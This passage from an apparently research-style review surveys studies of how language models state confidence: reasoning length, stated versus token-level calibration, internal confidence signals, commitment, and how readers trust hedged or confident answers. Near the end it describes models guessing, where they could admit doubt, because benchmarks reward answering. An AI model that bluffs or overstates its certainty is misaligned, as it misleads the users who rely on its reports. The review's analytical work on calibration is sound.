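Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reached a less favorable conclusion about reasoning. They gave models 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body. The models had to guess whether the panel had labeled its confidence in each statement as low, medium, high or very high.

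Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 41.7% of the labels correctly without reasoning. Its accuracy peaked at 45.0% with a limit of 64 to 192 reasoning tokens, fell to 35.7% with a limit of 768, and returned to 41.7% with the maximum of 24,576. The test had only 300 statements, so each figure has a margin of error of five or six points and the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. The model's labels were also too confident compared with the experts' labels, and the excess grew from 6% without reasoning to 21.3% with a limit of 384 tokens. On a similar test about which substances cause cancer, it grew from 15.6% to 35.6%.

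The models were much more accurate on the climate statements when they could search the web. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3%, and Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than further reasoning. That may be true, but this test can't establish it, because the published reports print the confidence label right after each statement. A model that searched for the statement could have found the label, and Lacombe and colleagues don't rule this out.

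### Why the studies disagree

The most important difference is probably how confidence is measured. After comparing Canberra and Sydney at length, a model can answer "Canberra" and say it is 60% sure. The probability of "Canberra" when it writes the answer may be 0.99, because the model has already settled on that city in its reasoning. Its stated confidence can still reflect doubts raised in that reasoning. So reasoning can make token-level confidence worse and stated confidence better in the same response.

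The P(True) results fit this explanation. The prompt for this measure gave the model the question, the picture and the answer, but not the reasoning behind the answer, and Welch and colleagues found no systematic increase in P(True). A separate remedy is to ask for confidence before the model reasons.

The studies also tested different kinds of reasoning. Fu and colleagues asked ordinary models for a few steps, which leaves little room for alternatives, while Yoon and colleagues tested models that often reconsider. But exploratory reasoning doesn't seem to fix the problems with token-level confidence, which did worst of all in the version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason. Stated confidence also didn't reliably become better calibrated when Yoon and colleagues made reasoning models continue by adding "Wait," to the end of their reasoning. This agrees with the results from Lacombe and colleagues,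 who varied the amount of reasoning within one model.

The climate task also differs from the others because the model has to judge how confident a panel of scientists was, and it can't work that out just by thinking longer about a sentence from their report. When a model works through a trivia question, it may notice that it can't rule out a second answer, which is a good reason to be less sure. Its errors on the climate task are about the scientists' confidence, so they reveal little about its confidence in its own answers.

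*Uncovering Superficial Cues* recorded both token probabilities and stated ratings after the same reasoning, and found overconfidence in both. It didn't compare these results with answers given without reasoning, so it can't show whether the reasoning caused the overconfidence. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

### The lock-in model

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, offer a formal account of how reasoning could cause overconfidence. In their model, the system first settles on a guess h, such as Sydney. It then writes reasoning tokens R₁, R₂ and so on, each of which depends on the guess and the earlier tokens. Finally, it states a confidence based on how consistently the reasoning supports the guess:

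C = (number of tokens that support h) ÷ t

confidence = g(C),

where t is the number of tokens so far and g is a function that never decreases as C increases. As the text in favor of Sydney accumulates, the next token becomes more likely to support Sydney too, so C tends to rise. Whether the answer is right depends only on the first guess. More reasoning therefore raises confidence but leaves accuracy unchanged.

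Hiremath and Hiremath's theoretical model assumes that confidence follows internal consistency rather than deriving it, so it can't answer this report's title question, even for a language model's own reasoning. It also assumes that the reasoning never changes the language model's guess. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models sometimes revise their answers, and the reasoning models that Yoon and colleagues tested lowered their confidence when they considered an alternative.

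Hiremath and Hiremath predict that as a model reasons more, its calibration error will first fall, because reasoning corrects simple mistakes, and then rise as the model becomes fixed on an answer. They tested this with 47 trick questions, but varied the amount of reasoning only for Llama 3.1 8B. The average confidence in the table is the reported accuracy plus the reported gap between confidence and accuracy.

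| Reasoning | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Average confidence | Reported calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.493 | 0.954 | 0.044 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.249 | 0.981 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.336 | 0.989 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.245 | 0.984 | 0.015 |

The reported calibration error rises and then falls, which is the reverse of the prediction. There is a more basic problem with these figures, because the expected calibration error can never be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy:

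Σ wₖ |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ| ≥ |Σ wₖ (accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ)|,

where wₖ is the share of answers in group k. The right-hand side is the overall gap. With a gap of 0.493, the calibration error must be at least 0.493, so the reported 0.044 can't be correct for the same set of answers. The other three rows have the same problem.

The accuracy and confidence figures give little support to the lock-in model either. Between no reasoning and heavy reasoning, average confidence rose by 3 percentage points and accuracy by 28, so the language model became less overconfident. But its confidence without reasoning was already so close to 100% that the test could hardly have detected a large rise. Hiremath and Hiremath could also use only 574 of 1,368 responses, partly because many didn't state an answer and a confidence in a usable form. If uncertain responses were more likely to drop out, the model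 would look more confident than it was.

They also cite a wrong answer that survived light reasoning as evidence of lock-in, where a model sticks to its first guess. Asked whether "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply that all C are A, the model answered yes with full confidence, both without reasoning and after a few sentences of it. But these were separate runs, so the first answer wasn't in the context of the second, and the model may have made the same logical mistake twice. Testing for lock-in would require inserting different first guesses into the reasoning and checking whether the model keeps them.

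### Phrases and length

If confidence depended on the consistency of the reasoning, the words that affect confidence should be ones that matter to the argument. *Uncovering Superficial Cues* used a regression to find which sequences of one to five words in a model's reasoning went with a higher probability for the chosen option. The reasoning came from seven models answering 21,500 multiple-choice questions.

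Many of the phrases associated with a model's confidence had little to do with its argument. In a small reasoning model based on Qwen, "looking", "yes" and "options answer" went with higher confidence, while "consider", "perhaps" and "really stuck" went with lower confidence. The phrase "answer wait let" went with higher confidence, even though "wait" suggests doubt. Across several models, confidence was also associated with meaningless repetitions such as "option option" and "step step". Few phrases predicted both confidence and accuracy.

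The phrases might accompany a confidence level without affecting it, because a model will write "really stuck" more often when a question is hard for it. To test this, the study told the models to avoid the five phrases most strongly associated with high confidence. Calibration error fell in six of the seven models and stayed the same in the seventh, GPT-oss. In Nemotron, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, it fell from 0.415 to 0.334.

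In the opposite test, the models were instructed to use these phrases, which should have made overconfidence worse. The paper's text reports that it did, but its results show that calibration error fell in five of the seven models. If both avoiding and using the phrases reduce the error, some of the effect probably comes from the extra instructions. The instruction to avoid the phrases also included a warning that such phrases lead to overconfidence. Without this warning, avoiding the phrases lowered Nemotron's error only to 0.404.

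Changes in accuracy make the results harder to interpret. When Phi-4 mini had to use the phrases, its accuracy fell from 66% to 25% and its calibration error fell from 0.285 to 0.132. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the calibration error, so its average confidence can't have been above about 38%. The model had been overconfident at 66% accuracy, so its confidence fell a lot when it used phrases that were supposed to raise it. The study therefore gives good evidence that wording and confidence are connected, but weaker evidence that these phrases raise confidence.

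The estimated effect of reasoning length on confidence was close to zero and differed in direction between models. The instruction to avoid the phrases made the reasoning considerably shorter, but responses of similar length had similar confidence with and without it. Welch and colleagues found that longer reasoning went with lower confidence, probably because models write more about harder questions. Neither result suggests that writing more by itself makes a model more confident.

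### Forecasts written as stories

A model can also write a story before giving a probability. Van Pham and Scott Cunningham reported in 2024 that GPT-4 was good at predicting award winners when they asked it to write a scene of a family watching the ceremony. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested a similar method on 334 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, covering politics, economics, health and other subjects. The events took place after the models' training data ended.

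Twelve models answered each question in two ways, with the same news summaries. In the direct version, Lu told the model that it was an expert forecaster and asked it to consider what might raise or lower the probability. In the story version, the model wrote a conversation between two well-known forecasters, Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, set on the day the outcome became known. Lu scored the median of five predictions with the Brier score, the average squared error. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

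| Model | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

Eleven of the twelve models did worse with the story. Qwen3-235B did slightly better, but its improvement and GPT-4o's small decline are both well within the margin of error. On a separate set of 130 questions, ten of the twelve did worse.

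The two prompts differed in content as well as form. The story prompt stated that the forecasters are never wrong, because without this instruction the models sometimes wrote scenes in which the two forecasters regretted a failed prediction. An infallible expert speaking on the day of the outcome should sound certain, so a model that follows these instructions has a reason to write an extreme probability. The direct prompt encouraged the model to weigh reasons on both sides.

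A Brier score can get worse from too little confidence as well as from too much. In the story version, both Claude Sonnet models gave a probability of about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. So at least for these two models, writing a story with infallible experts made the probabilities too cautious.

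## What a stated confidence number measures

A model's "80%" could come from the probabilities of its answer's tokens, from a separate check of the answer, or from little more than a tendency to write high numbers. Comparing stated confidence with accuracy and with token-level confidence helps narrow down the source. Experiments on models' internal calculations narrow it down further, but their results conflict on what the number represents.

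### Stated and token-level confidence on benchmarks

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that token probabilities could be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that models could learn to predict whether their own answers were right. In 2023 Katherine Tian and colleagues found that in chatbots trained on human feedback, stated confidence was often better calibrated than token probabilities, though results were mixed for the open model Llama 2 70B Chat. But in 2024 Miao Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence was usually too high, especially on harder tasks.

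In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) compared models' stated confidence with the probabilities they assigned to their answers. They asked four models to add "certain" or "uncertain" to short factual answers. ChatGPT was right 42% of the time but called itself uncertain only 21% of the time. Its label matched the outcome for 53% of answers, fewer than the 58% it would have matched by calling every answer uncertain. A rule based on the answer's perplexity matched 67%. For Llama 2 7B, however, even the perplexity rule barely beat a constant "uncertain", by 73% to 70%.

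In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested newer small models with several versions of each prompt. The table shows expected calibration errors for five of these models on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with up to ten options.

| Model | Accuracy | Error of token-level confidence | Error of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
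| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4 mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

On average, stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token-level confidence on the same questions. On four easier tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic, neither measure was reliably better. A model that writes "90%" for every question would produce this pattern, because it would look well calibrated on any task where it was right about 90% of the time.

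These figures also depend on how researchers collect them. With one wording of the prompt, Mistral gave a readable confidence in only 0.2% of its responses on a film-review sentiment task. The choice of how to rescale the probabilities of the answer letters changed the error of token-level confidence by 0.149 on average, a large change but smaller than any of the gaps in the table.

In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) tested 23 versions of open models in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, token-level confidence was the best calibrated measure, followed by sampling agreement, then phrases such as "probably", and finally stated percentages. Some models stated less than 25% confidence on four-option questions, where a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

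Token-level confidence was no longer better calibrated than phrases when Terranova and colleagues removed the options and had models write their own answers. Its calibration error was 0.537, compared with 0.490 for phrases. The probability of the letter B reflects a choice between four answers, but the average probability of the words in a free answer also reflects how predictable the wording is.

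In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) tested seven models on exam questions in English and 16 African languages. In English, stated and token-level confidence were about equally well calibrated. In the African languages, the calibration error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token-level confidence. The models sometimes gave different answers under the prompts used for the two measures, but the calibration gap remained on questions where the answers agreed. Stated confidence was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.71 in English and 0.54 in the African languages, compared with 0.82 and 0.60 for token-level confidence.

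All three studies used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. They give good reason to distrust the confidence percentages that small models state on hard questions, but the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

### Why calibration can't settle the question

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence number might follow plausibility instead of evidence. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in every answer that sounds plausible and 40% in every other answer. The table shows how it might do on an ordinary benchmark and on questions picked to mislead it.

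| Questions | How the answers sound | Answers | Correct | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Plausible | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Ordinary | Implausible | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Misleading | Plausible | 100 | 50 | 80% |

On the ordinary questions, the model has a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.71. On the misleading questions, its calibration error is 0.30 and its AUROC is 0.5. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) also measured an AUROC of 0.71 for Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence on trivia questions.

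The model does well on ordinary questions because true answers usually sound more plausible than false ones. To expose the model's reliance on plausibility, a benchmark needs enough true answers that sound odd and false ones that sound natural, which most benchmarks lack.

Calibration can also improve without any change in the model. For each language, Grimbly fitted a simple formula that converts a model's confidence into a more accurate probability. In the African languages, this reduced the calibration error of stated confidence to 0.04 but left its AUROC near chance. Such a formula keeps all the answers in the same order, so it can't move a right answer above a wrong one.

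*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes additional tests of whether confidence stays the same when the prompt or answer is reworded and changes when the answer's meaning changes. Stated confidence was not very robust to rewording, though larger models were more stable. These tests are useful, but a model whose confidence follows plausibility could also pass them, since a reworded answer sounds about as plausible as the original and an answer with a different meaning often doesn't.

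### A signal just after the answer

Researchers have studied how models produce the confidence number to find out what it represents. For every token, a model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them in a series of layers. A mechanism called attention lets the activations at one token depend on those at earlier tokens, but not later ones.

Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break, instructions listing ten confidence phrases, and a colon. Gemma then had to write one of the phrases. It could compute its confidence at the colon, after reading the request, or compute it as soon as the answer was complete and retrieve it later. The line break helps distinguish these possibilities. Activations there can't depend on the instructions that follow, so any confidence signal there must have formed before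 the request.

The first experiment used steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations while it runs. Kumaran and colleagues calculated these numbers by subtracting the average activations for answers with low stated confidence from the average for answers with high stated confidence. Gemma stated higher confidence when they added this difference at the line break and lower confidence when they subtracted it. The effect peaked in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon, so the signal seems to form at the line break first. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

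Next they tested whether the line break held enough information to restore Gemma's confidence after the answer was removed. They replaced the answer's activations with averages from 100 other questions, and Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest level. They then put back the original activations at the line break, one layer at a time, a technique called patching. Some of the confidence returned, most of all at layer 25, even though the answer's activations were still averages.

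The activations at the line break might have stored the answer itself rather than a judgment about it. To check this, Kumaran and colleagues moved these activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered Gemma's confidence in a high-confidence answer, and activations from a high-confidence answer raised its confidence in a low-confidence one. Swaps between answers with similar confidence didn't produce these shifts. Since the question and answer stayed the same, the activations must carry something about confidence that isn't specific to one answer.

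A last set of experiments traced the signal's route by blocking attention between particular tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon's direct attention to the question or the answer changed about 10% of the stated numbers, no more than in a control condition. Blocking its attention to the line break changed up to 21%. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. The signal therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

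Blocking this route left most of the confidence numbers unchanged, so the signal probably has other routes too. In the longer prompt, cutting the link between the colon and the line break had no effect, perhaps because the hundred or more tokens between them can also carry the signal. Kumaran and colleagues describe the route through the line break as dominant in the settings they studied. They found similar signals in Qwen2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. In Magistral, disrupting the line break alone had little effect, apparently because the reasoning text carried the same information.

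The signal contains more than token-level confidence. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Steering at the token just before the answer, where Gemma computes the probabilities for the answer's first token, didn't affect its stated confidence. The comparison of 10% with 38% is somewhat uneven, because the activations consist of thousands of numbers that feed into the output, so they would help predict the stated confidence whatever they represented.

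### Whether a good fit means a true answer

Kumaran and colleagues describe the signal as an evaluation of "question-answer fit", but a wrong answer can also fit a question in some ways. "Sydney" fits a question about Australia's capital because it is a famous Australian city, though the capital is Canberra. A check of only these features could produce all the results above, since it would take place after the answer, provide information beyond token probabilities, and work fairly well on trivia.

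The interventions can't rule this out, because Kumaran and colleagues sorted answers by stated confidence, not by truth or plausibility. The average log probability of an answer's tokens also separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than stated confidence did, so the extra information in the signal may not be mainly about truth.

An experiment could vary truth and plausibility separately. Someone who doesn't know Scotland's national animal would find "the red deer" more plausible than "the unicorn", but the unicorn is correct. Researchers could collect many such questions, choose the ones a model reliably gets right, and supply both answers. The signal at the line break should be stronger for the unicorn if it tracks what the model knows, and stronger for the red deer if it tracks plausibility. The test would also need obscure facts, because the unicorn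 is a popular quiz answer and a model might simply recognize the familiar pairing.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, ran a related test on Qwen2.5 3B. They took questions the model had answered wrongly, such as Henry Feilden's occupation, which it gave as "architect". They replaced each answer with another one and asked the model for its confidence from 0 to 99. To measure its preference for high numbers, they took its average score for numbers such as 85 and subtracted its average score for numbers such as 15, using the scores before the model converts them into probabilities.

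| Replacement | Example | Average change in preference for high numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Right answer, reworded | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 |

All four replacements lowered the preference by about the same amount. Plausibility made only a small difference, even though a board game isn't an occupation. Whether the answer was the model's own mattered most.

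If the model believes that Feilden was an architect, it has good reason to doubt every other answer, including the right one. The result shows that its confidence follows its earlier choice, which may reflect a false belief. But a model that checked whether each answer fit the question should have doubted "board game" much more than "priest".

The way Zhao and colleagues chose their cases may also explain why the right answers did so badly. They searched for the source of overconfidence in cases where inserting the right answer sharply lowered the model's confidence, and set aside others where it raised confidence. When they analyzed those other cases separately, none of the ten most influential components were the same. So the model does sometimes respond to the truth, apparently through other parts of its network.

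The components behind the overconfidence were mostly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same for three sets of questions. Removing 3,000 of the model's more than 500,000 internal connections eliminated 75% to 79% of its bias toward high numbers in the selected cases. A similar removal in Llama 3.2 3B eliminated about 74%. These connections seem to raise the stated number in much the same way whatever the question is about.

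Weakening the ten most influential components improved calibration but did not always make the confidence numbers more informative. In Llama, replacing the components' outputs with an average reduced the calibration error on trivia questions from 0.570 to 0.018. A gentler adjustment left a larger calibration error, 0.063, but a smaller average squared error, 0.146 compared with 0.161. Averaging therefore produced better calibrated but less accurate forecasts, probably because it removed useful differences between answers.

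Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) go further in *ADVICE*, arguing that models are overconfident mainly because their stated confidence doesn't depend on their own answer. The probabilities a model gave to different confidence levels were usually almost identical after a correct answer and after an incorrect one. The model also attended less to the answer than to the question when it stated its confidence.

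Zhao and colleagues cite this as support, but their own results don't fit it very well. In their experiment, replacing the model's answer greatly reduced its preference for high numbers, so its confidence did depend on the answer, though not much on whether the replacement was right. The attention results in *ADVICE* are also compatible with the signal at the line break, because a model that has already stored its judgment there can state its confidence without attending much to the answer.

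A cleaner way to test whether a model is more confident in an answer that appears to be its own is to keep the answer the same. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) shows a model a question and an answer, and presents the answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. The answer's truth and its fit with the question are the same in both cases, so neither can explain any increase in confidence when the answer appears in the model's reply.

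The same paper finds that instruction-tuned models state less well calibrated confidence than their base models. Terranova and colleagues found the opposite for stated confidence, though they agree that instruction tuning worsens the calibration of token-level confidence. They suggest that instruction tuning helps with stated confidence because a model has to follow instructions to state it. The disagreement may therefore depend on how well a base model can handle the prompt.

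### Confidence as commitment

Dharshan Kumaran, who led the study on Gemma's line break, has since proposed a different interpretation. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) argues that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer.

The experiment has two phases. In the first, a model answers a question and states its confidence, with no mention of a later decision. In the second, it sees its answer again and decides whether to commit to it, so that a fictitious user receives it, or to abstain and say "I don't know". Kumaran can then test how well the confidence from the first phase predicts two things: whether the answer was right, and whether the model later committed to it. The decision–truth gap is the difference between the two:

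gap = AUROC for predicting commitment − AUROC for predicting correctness.

For example, if stated confidence predicts commitment with an AUROC of 0.75 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.60, the gap is 0.15.

Kumaran tested four models without reasoning, including GPT-4o, on two sets of multiple-choice questions, giving eight combinations of model and question set. The table compares the confidence the models stated, using one of ten phrases, with their token-level confidence, which Kumaran calibrated on separate questions.

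| Measure | Range of the gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (phrases) | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Calibrated token-level confidence | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

When models stated a number from 0 to 100 instead, the gap ranged from −0.05 to +0.25. Reasoning models showed the same pattern, with a positive gap for stated confidence in 15 of 16 combinations and a median of +0.16. The gap remained when Kumaran repeated the main test with a neutral prompt that didn't urge caution about committing.

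A positive gap alone doesn't show that stated confidence measures something other than the chance of being right. Suppose a model's stated confidence is an imperfect estimate of that chance, and the model abstains whenever the number is below 60%. The number then predicts the model's decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If it predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.65, the gap is 0.35.

Kumaran recognizes this problem and tries to solve it with a second analysis. He uses token-level confidence as a stand-in for the evidence behind an answer, since it predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. He then removes the part of stated confidence that token-level confidence can predict and tests what is left (the residual). He also does the reverse, testing the part of token-level confidence that stated confidence can't predict.

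| What remains | Median AUROC for commitment | Median AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence without the token-level part | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Token-level confidence without the stated part | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The residual of stated confidence still predicted the model's decision in all eight combinations but was close to chance at predicting correctness. Kumaran concludes that part of stated confidence reflects commitment rather than truth.

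This conclusion doesn't quite follow. Suppose that stated confidence is an estimate of correctness with some error, and that the model acts on this estimate:

stated confidence = evidence + error

abstain if evidence + error is below a threshold.

Removing the evidence leaves a residual that is only error. This error doesn't predict whether an answer is correct, but it does predict whether the model abstains, because the model used it in its decision. Kumaran writes that the residual should predict neither outcome if stated confidence is just a noisy estimate, but that is true only if the error affects the stated number and not the decision. The results therefore show that models' self-assessments contain errors that also affect what they do, but not that the stated number was never an estimate of correctness. Similarly, if someone wrongly remembers Sydney as Australia's capital, that false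 memory will make them both confident in the answer and willing to stand by it.

The error has to persist from the first phase to the second, so it can't be random variation between runs. Plausibility is an obvious candidate explanation, since an answer that sounds right will still sound right when the model sees it again. The commitment account and the plausibility account could therefore both be true. Kumaran does not determine which cues models use, but mentions several possible ones: fluency, ease of generation and how strongly the answer matches a familiar pattern.

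Kumaran also looked at the activations in Gemma 4 31B just after its answer, before the second prompt. A simple classifier trained on these activations predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. For activations at the end of the question, before Gemma had answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. So most of the information about the decision appeared once Gemma had given an answer.

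The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is not very surprising, because a model's decision depends on its own activations, while whether its answer is right also depends on facts it may never have learned. So even perfect access to everything a model knows wouldn't reveal all its mistakes.

Steering gives stronger evidence that stated confidence reflects something that affects a model's behavior. Kumaran found the direction in Gemma 4's activations that separates high from low stated confidence, and removed the part it shares with token-level confidence. Pushing the activations toward low confidence along the remaining direction made Gemma abstain more often. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, an earlier study by Kumaran and other colleagues, found that stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after accounting for token-level confidence.

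Several studies suggest that models also contain information about accuracy that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. In Gemma 4, the directions for correctness and for the later decision were nearly at right angles, so moving along one barely changes the other. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar separation between signals for accuracy and for stated confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), classifiers trained on small models' activations separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) suggests that training for better calibration mostly changes the late step that turns such a signal into a number.

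### Stories with a missing premise

Most of the studies above use trivia or exam questions, where the evidence is whatever a model learned in training. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) put the evidence into very short stories. In one, a stamp is in a yellow, white or black case. One version of the story rules out the white and black cases, and another rules out only the black one. The question is whether the stamp is in the yellow case.

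The answer is certainly yes if both cases are ruled out, but if only one is, either of the other two remains possible. The stories differ by a single premise, so logic alone determines the right level of confidence.

Mazzaccara and colleagues gave 450 such problems to Qwen3-4B, without letting it reason first. The evidence was insufficient in 300 of them. The model could express uncertainty in one of three ways, depending on the prompt.

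| How the model could express uncertainty | Wrongly certain when evidence was insufficient |
|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 14% |
| "I don't know" | 27% |
| A score below 5, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 80% |

The model usually recognized that the evidence was insufficient when it answered in words, but gave the highest score in most of the same cases when it answered with a number. So a high number doesn't necessarily mean a model has missed a gap in the evidence.

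The numerical prompt may make the model look more overconfident than it is. Mazzaccara and colleagues asked how confident the model was "about the answer to the yes/no question", but the model hadn't given an answer. A score of 5 would have been reasonable if the model was sure that the question had no definite answer. It would have been clearer to ask for the probability that the stamp is in the yellow case. However, they counted a score of 4 as uncertain, which makes the model look less overconfident than a stricter rule would.

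They then searched the model's middle layers for features (recurring patterns of activation) that distinguish certain from uncertain responses. Many features active in both kinds of story supported a certain answer, while a small group active only in uncertain stories pushed the model toward words such as "might". The model therefore seems to answer with certainty by default and to express doubt only when this small group is active enough.

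Strengthening 20 of these features corrected 32 of 34 overconfident answers given in words and turned 30 of 82 wrong answers into "I don't know". But it brought only 1 of 241 overconfident scores below 5, because the model already gave the score of 5 an average probability of about 0.95. The signal that makes this model hedge in words hardly affects its numeric scores. This result comes from one small model, and larger models or ones that reason first may behave differently.

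### Testing coherence inside a model

None of these experiments manipulated narrative coherence. Mazzaccara and colleagues used stories, but they varied the evidence, and a story that rules out one case is as coherent as one that rules out two. Zhao and colleagues came closest to varying plausibility when they replaced "architect" with "priest" or "board game", but a one-word answer has no parts that can support one another.

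Researchers could use the signal at the line break to test the effect of coherence more directly. As in the earlier test design, they could put a coherent or an incoherent version of a passage before a question, with the same evidence in both versions. They could then measure the signal just after the answer, along with the stated number and the probability of the answer's tokens.

If the coherent passage strengthened the signal and raised the number, it would have affected the model's judgment of the answer. Copying the activations from the incoherent version into the coherent one should then lower the number. If the number rose but the signal stayed the same, the passage would probably have affected only the last step, which produces the stated confidence.

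## Reporting uncertainty honestly

To report uncertainty honestly, a model should use the evidence to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct, then state a number that matches its best estimate.

A model can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose the evidence justifies a probability of 0.31, as it did with the single witness, but a well-told story raises the model's estimate to 0.60. If the model states 60%, it reports its estimate accurately but still misleads the user. Another model might keep its estimate at 0.31 and write "90%" out of habit. The first model needs to weigh evidence better, while the second only needs to report its existing estimate.

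The first condition is hard to test because nobody can look up a model's best estimate. The usual measures of confidence often disagree, and according to Kumaran, the stated number partly reflects how readily the model stands by its answer. The second condition is easier to test from outside, because anyone can change the evidence and see whether the number changes.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It lists "expressing uncertainty" among the ways to limit harm from mistakes such as a wrong medication dose. It also explains that some models reason in a hidden chain of thought, which users see at most in summary. Doubts that come up there may reach the user only if the model includes them in its final answer.

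Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline in the February 2025 version of the spec. Guidelines are the easiest instructions to override, and context alone can override them. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly permits swearing. By the same logic, a request for a short, punchy answer might permit the model to leave out caveats. The rule against lying had higher authority, and a user could override it only by saying so explicitly.

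Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence. A model that accepts whatever sounds plausible can still be calibrated on ordinary questions.

### What readers make of it

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people questions with a language model's answers and explanations. The participants estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's confidence. The models were right on 50% to 63% of the questions. When the models explained their answers in their usual way, participants tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

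In a second experiment, the models were prompted to write explanations at three lengths and three levels of certainty. Longer explanations made participants more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Because the prompt determined the length, a long explanation didn't indicate that the model knew more, but readers outside the experiment have no way of knowing why an explanation is long.

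Steyvers and colleagues also found a partial remedy. When explanations hedged where the model's internal confidence was low and used firm language where it was high, participants judged the answers' accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But if a good story has raised the model's confidence, wording that matches that confidence will make the reader more confident too.

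Words such as "I think" also mean different things to different readers. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models from 2024 answer exam questions in five languages and say how certain they were. When GPT-4o used strongly confident wording, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. Llama 3.1 8B was wrong in about half of its strongly confident answers across the five languages.

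GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions of certainty were weak. To test whether this made readers more careful, Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual people hard geography questions with only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's…", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than on its English counterpart, so the extra hedging gave them little protection against wrong answers.

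Leaving out uncertainty doesn't help either. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied even more on answers that stated no confidence level than on strongly confident ones.

Models may guess instead of admitting doubt because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", an argument by OpenAI that The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* describes. OpenAI proposes penalizing wrong answers instead. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and abstention earns 0. A model with a probability p of being right then gains by answering only if

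p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k ÷ (1 + k).

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a guess is worthwhile whenever it has any chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three (k = 3) and abstaining scores zero, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

### Rating the rivals

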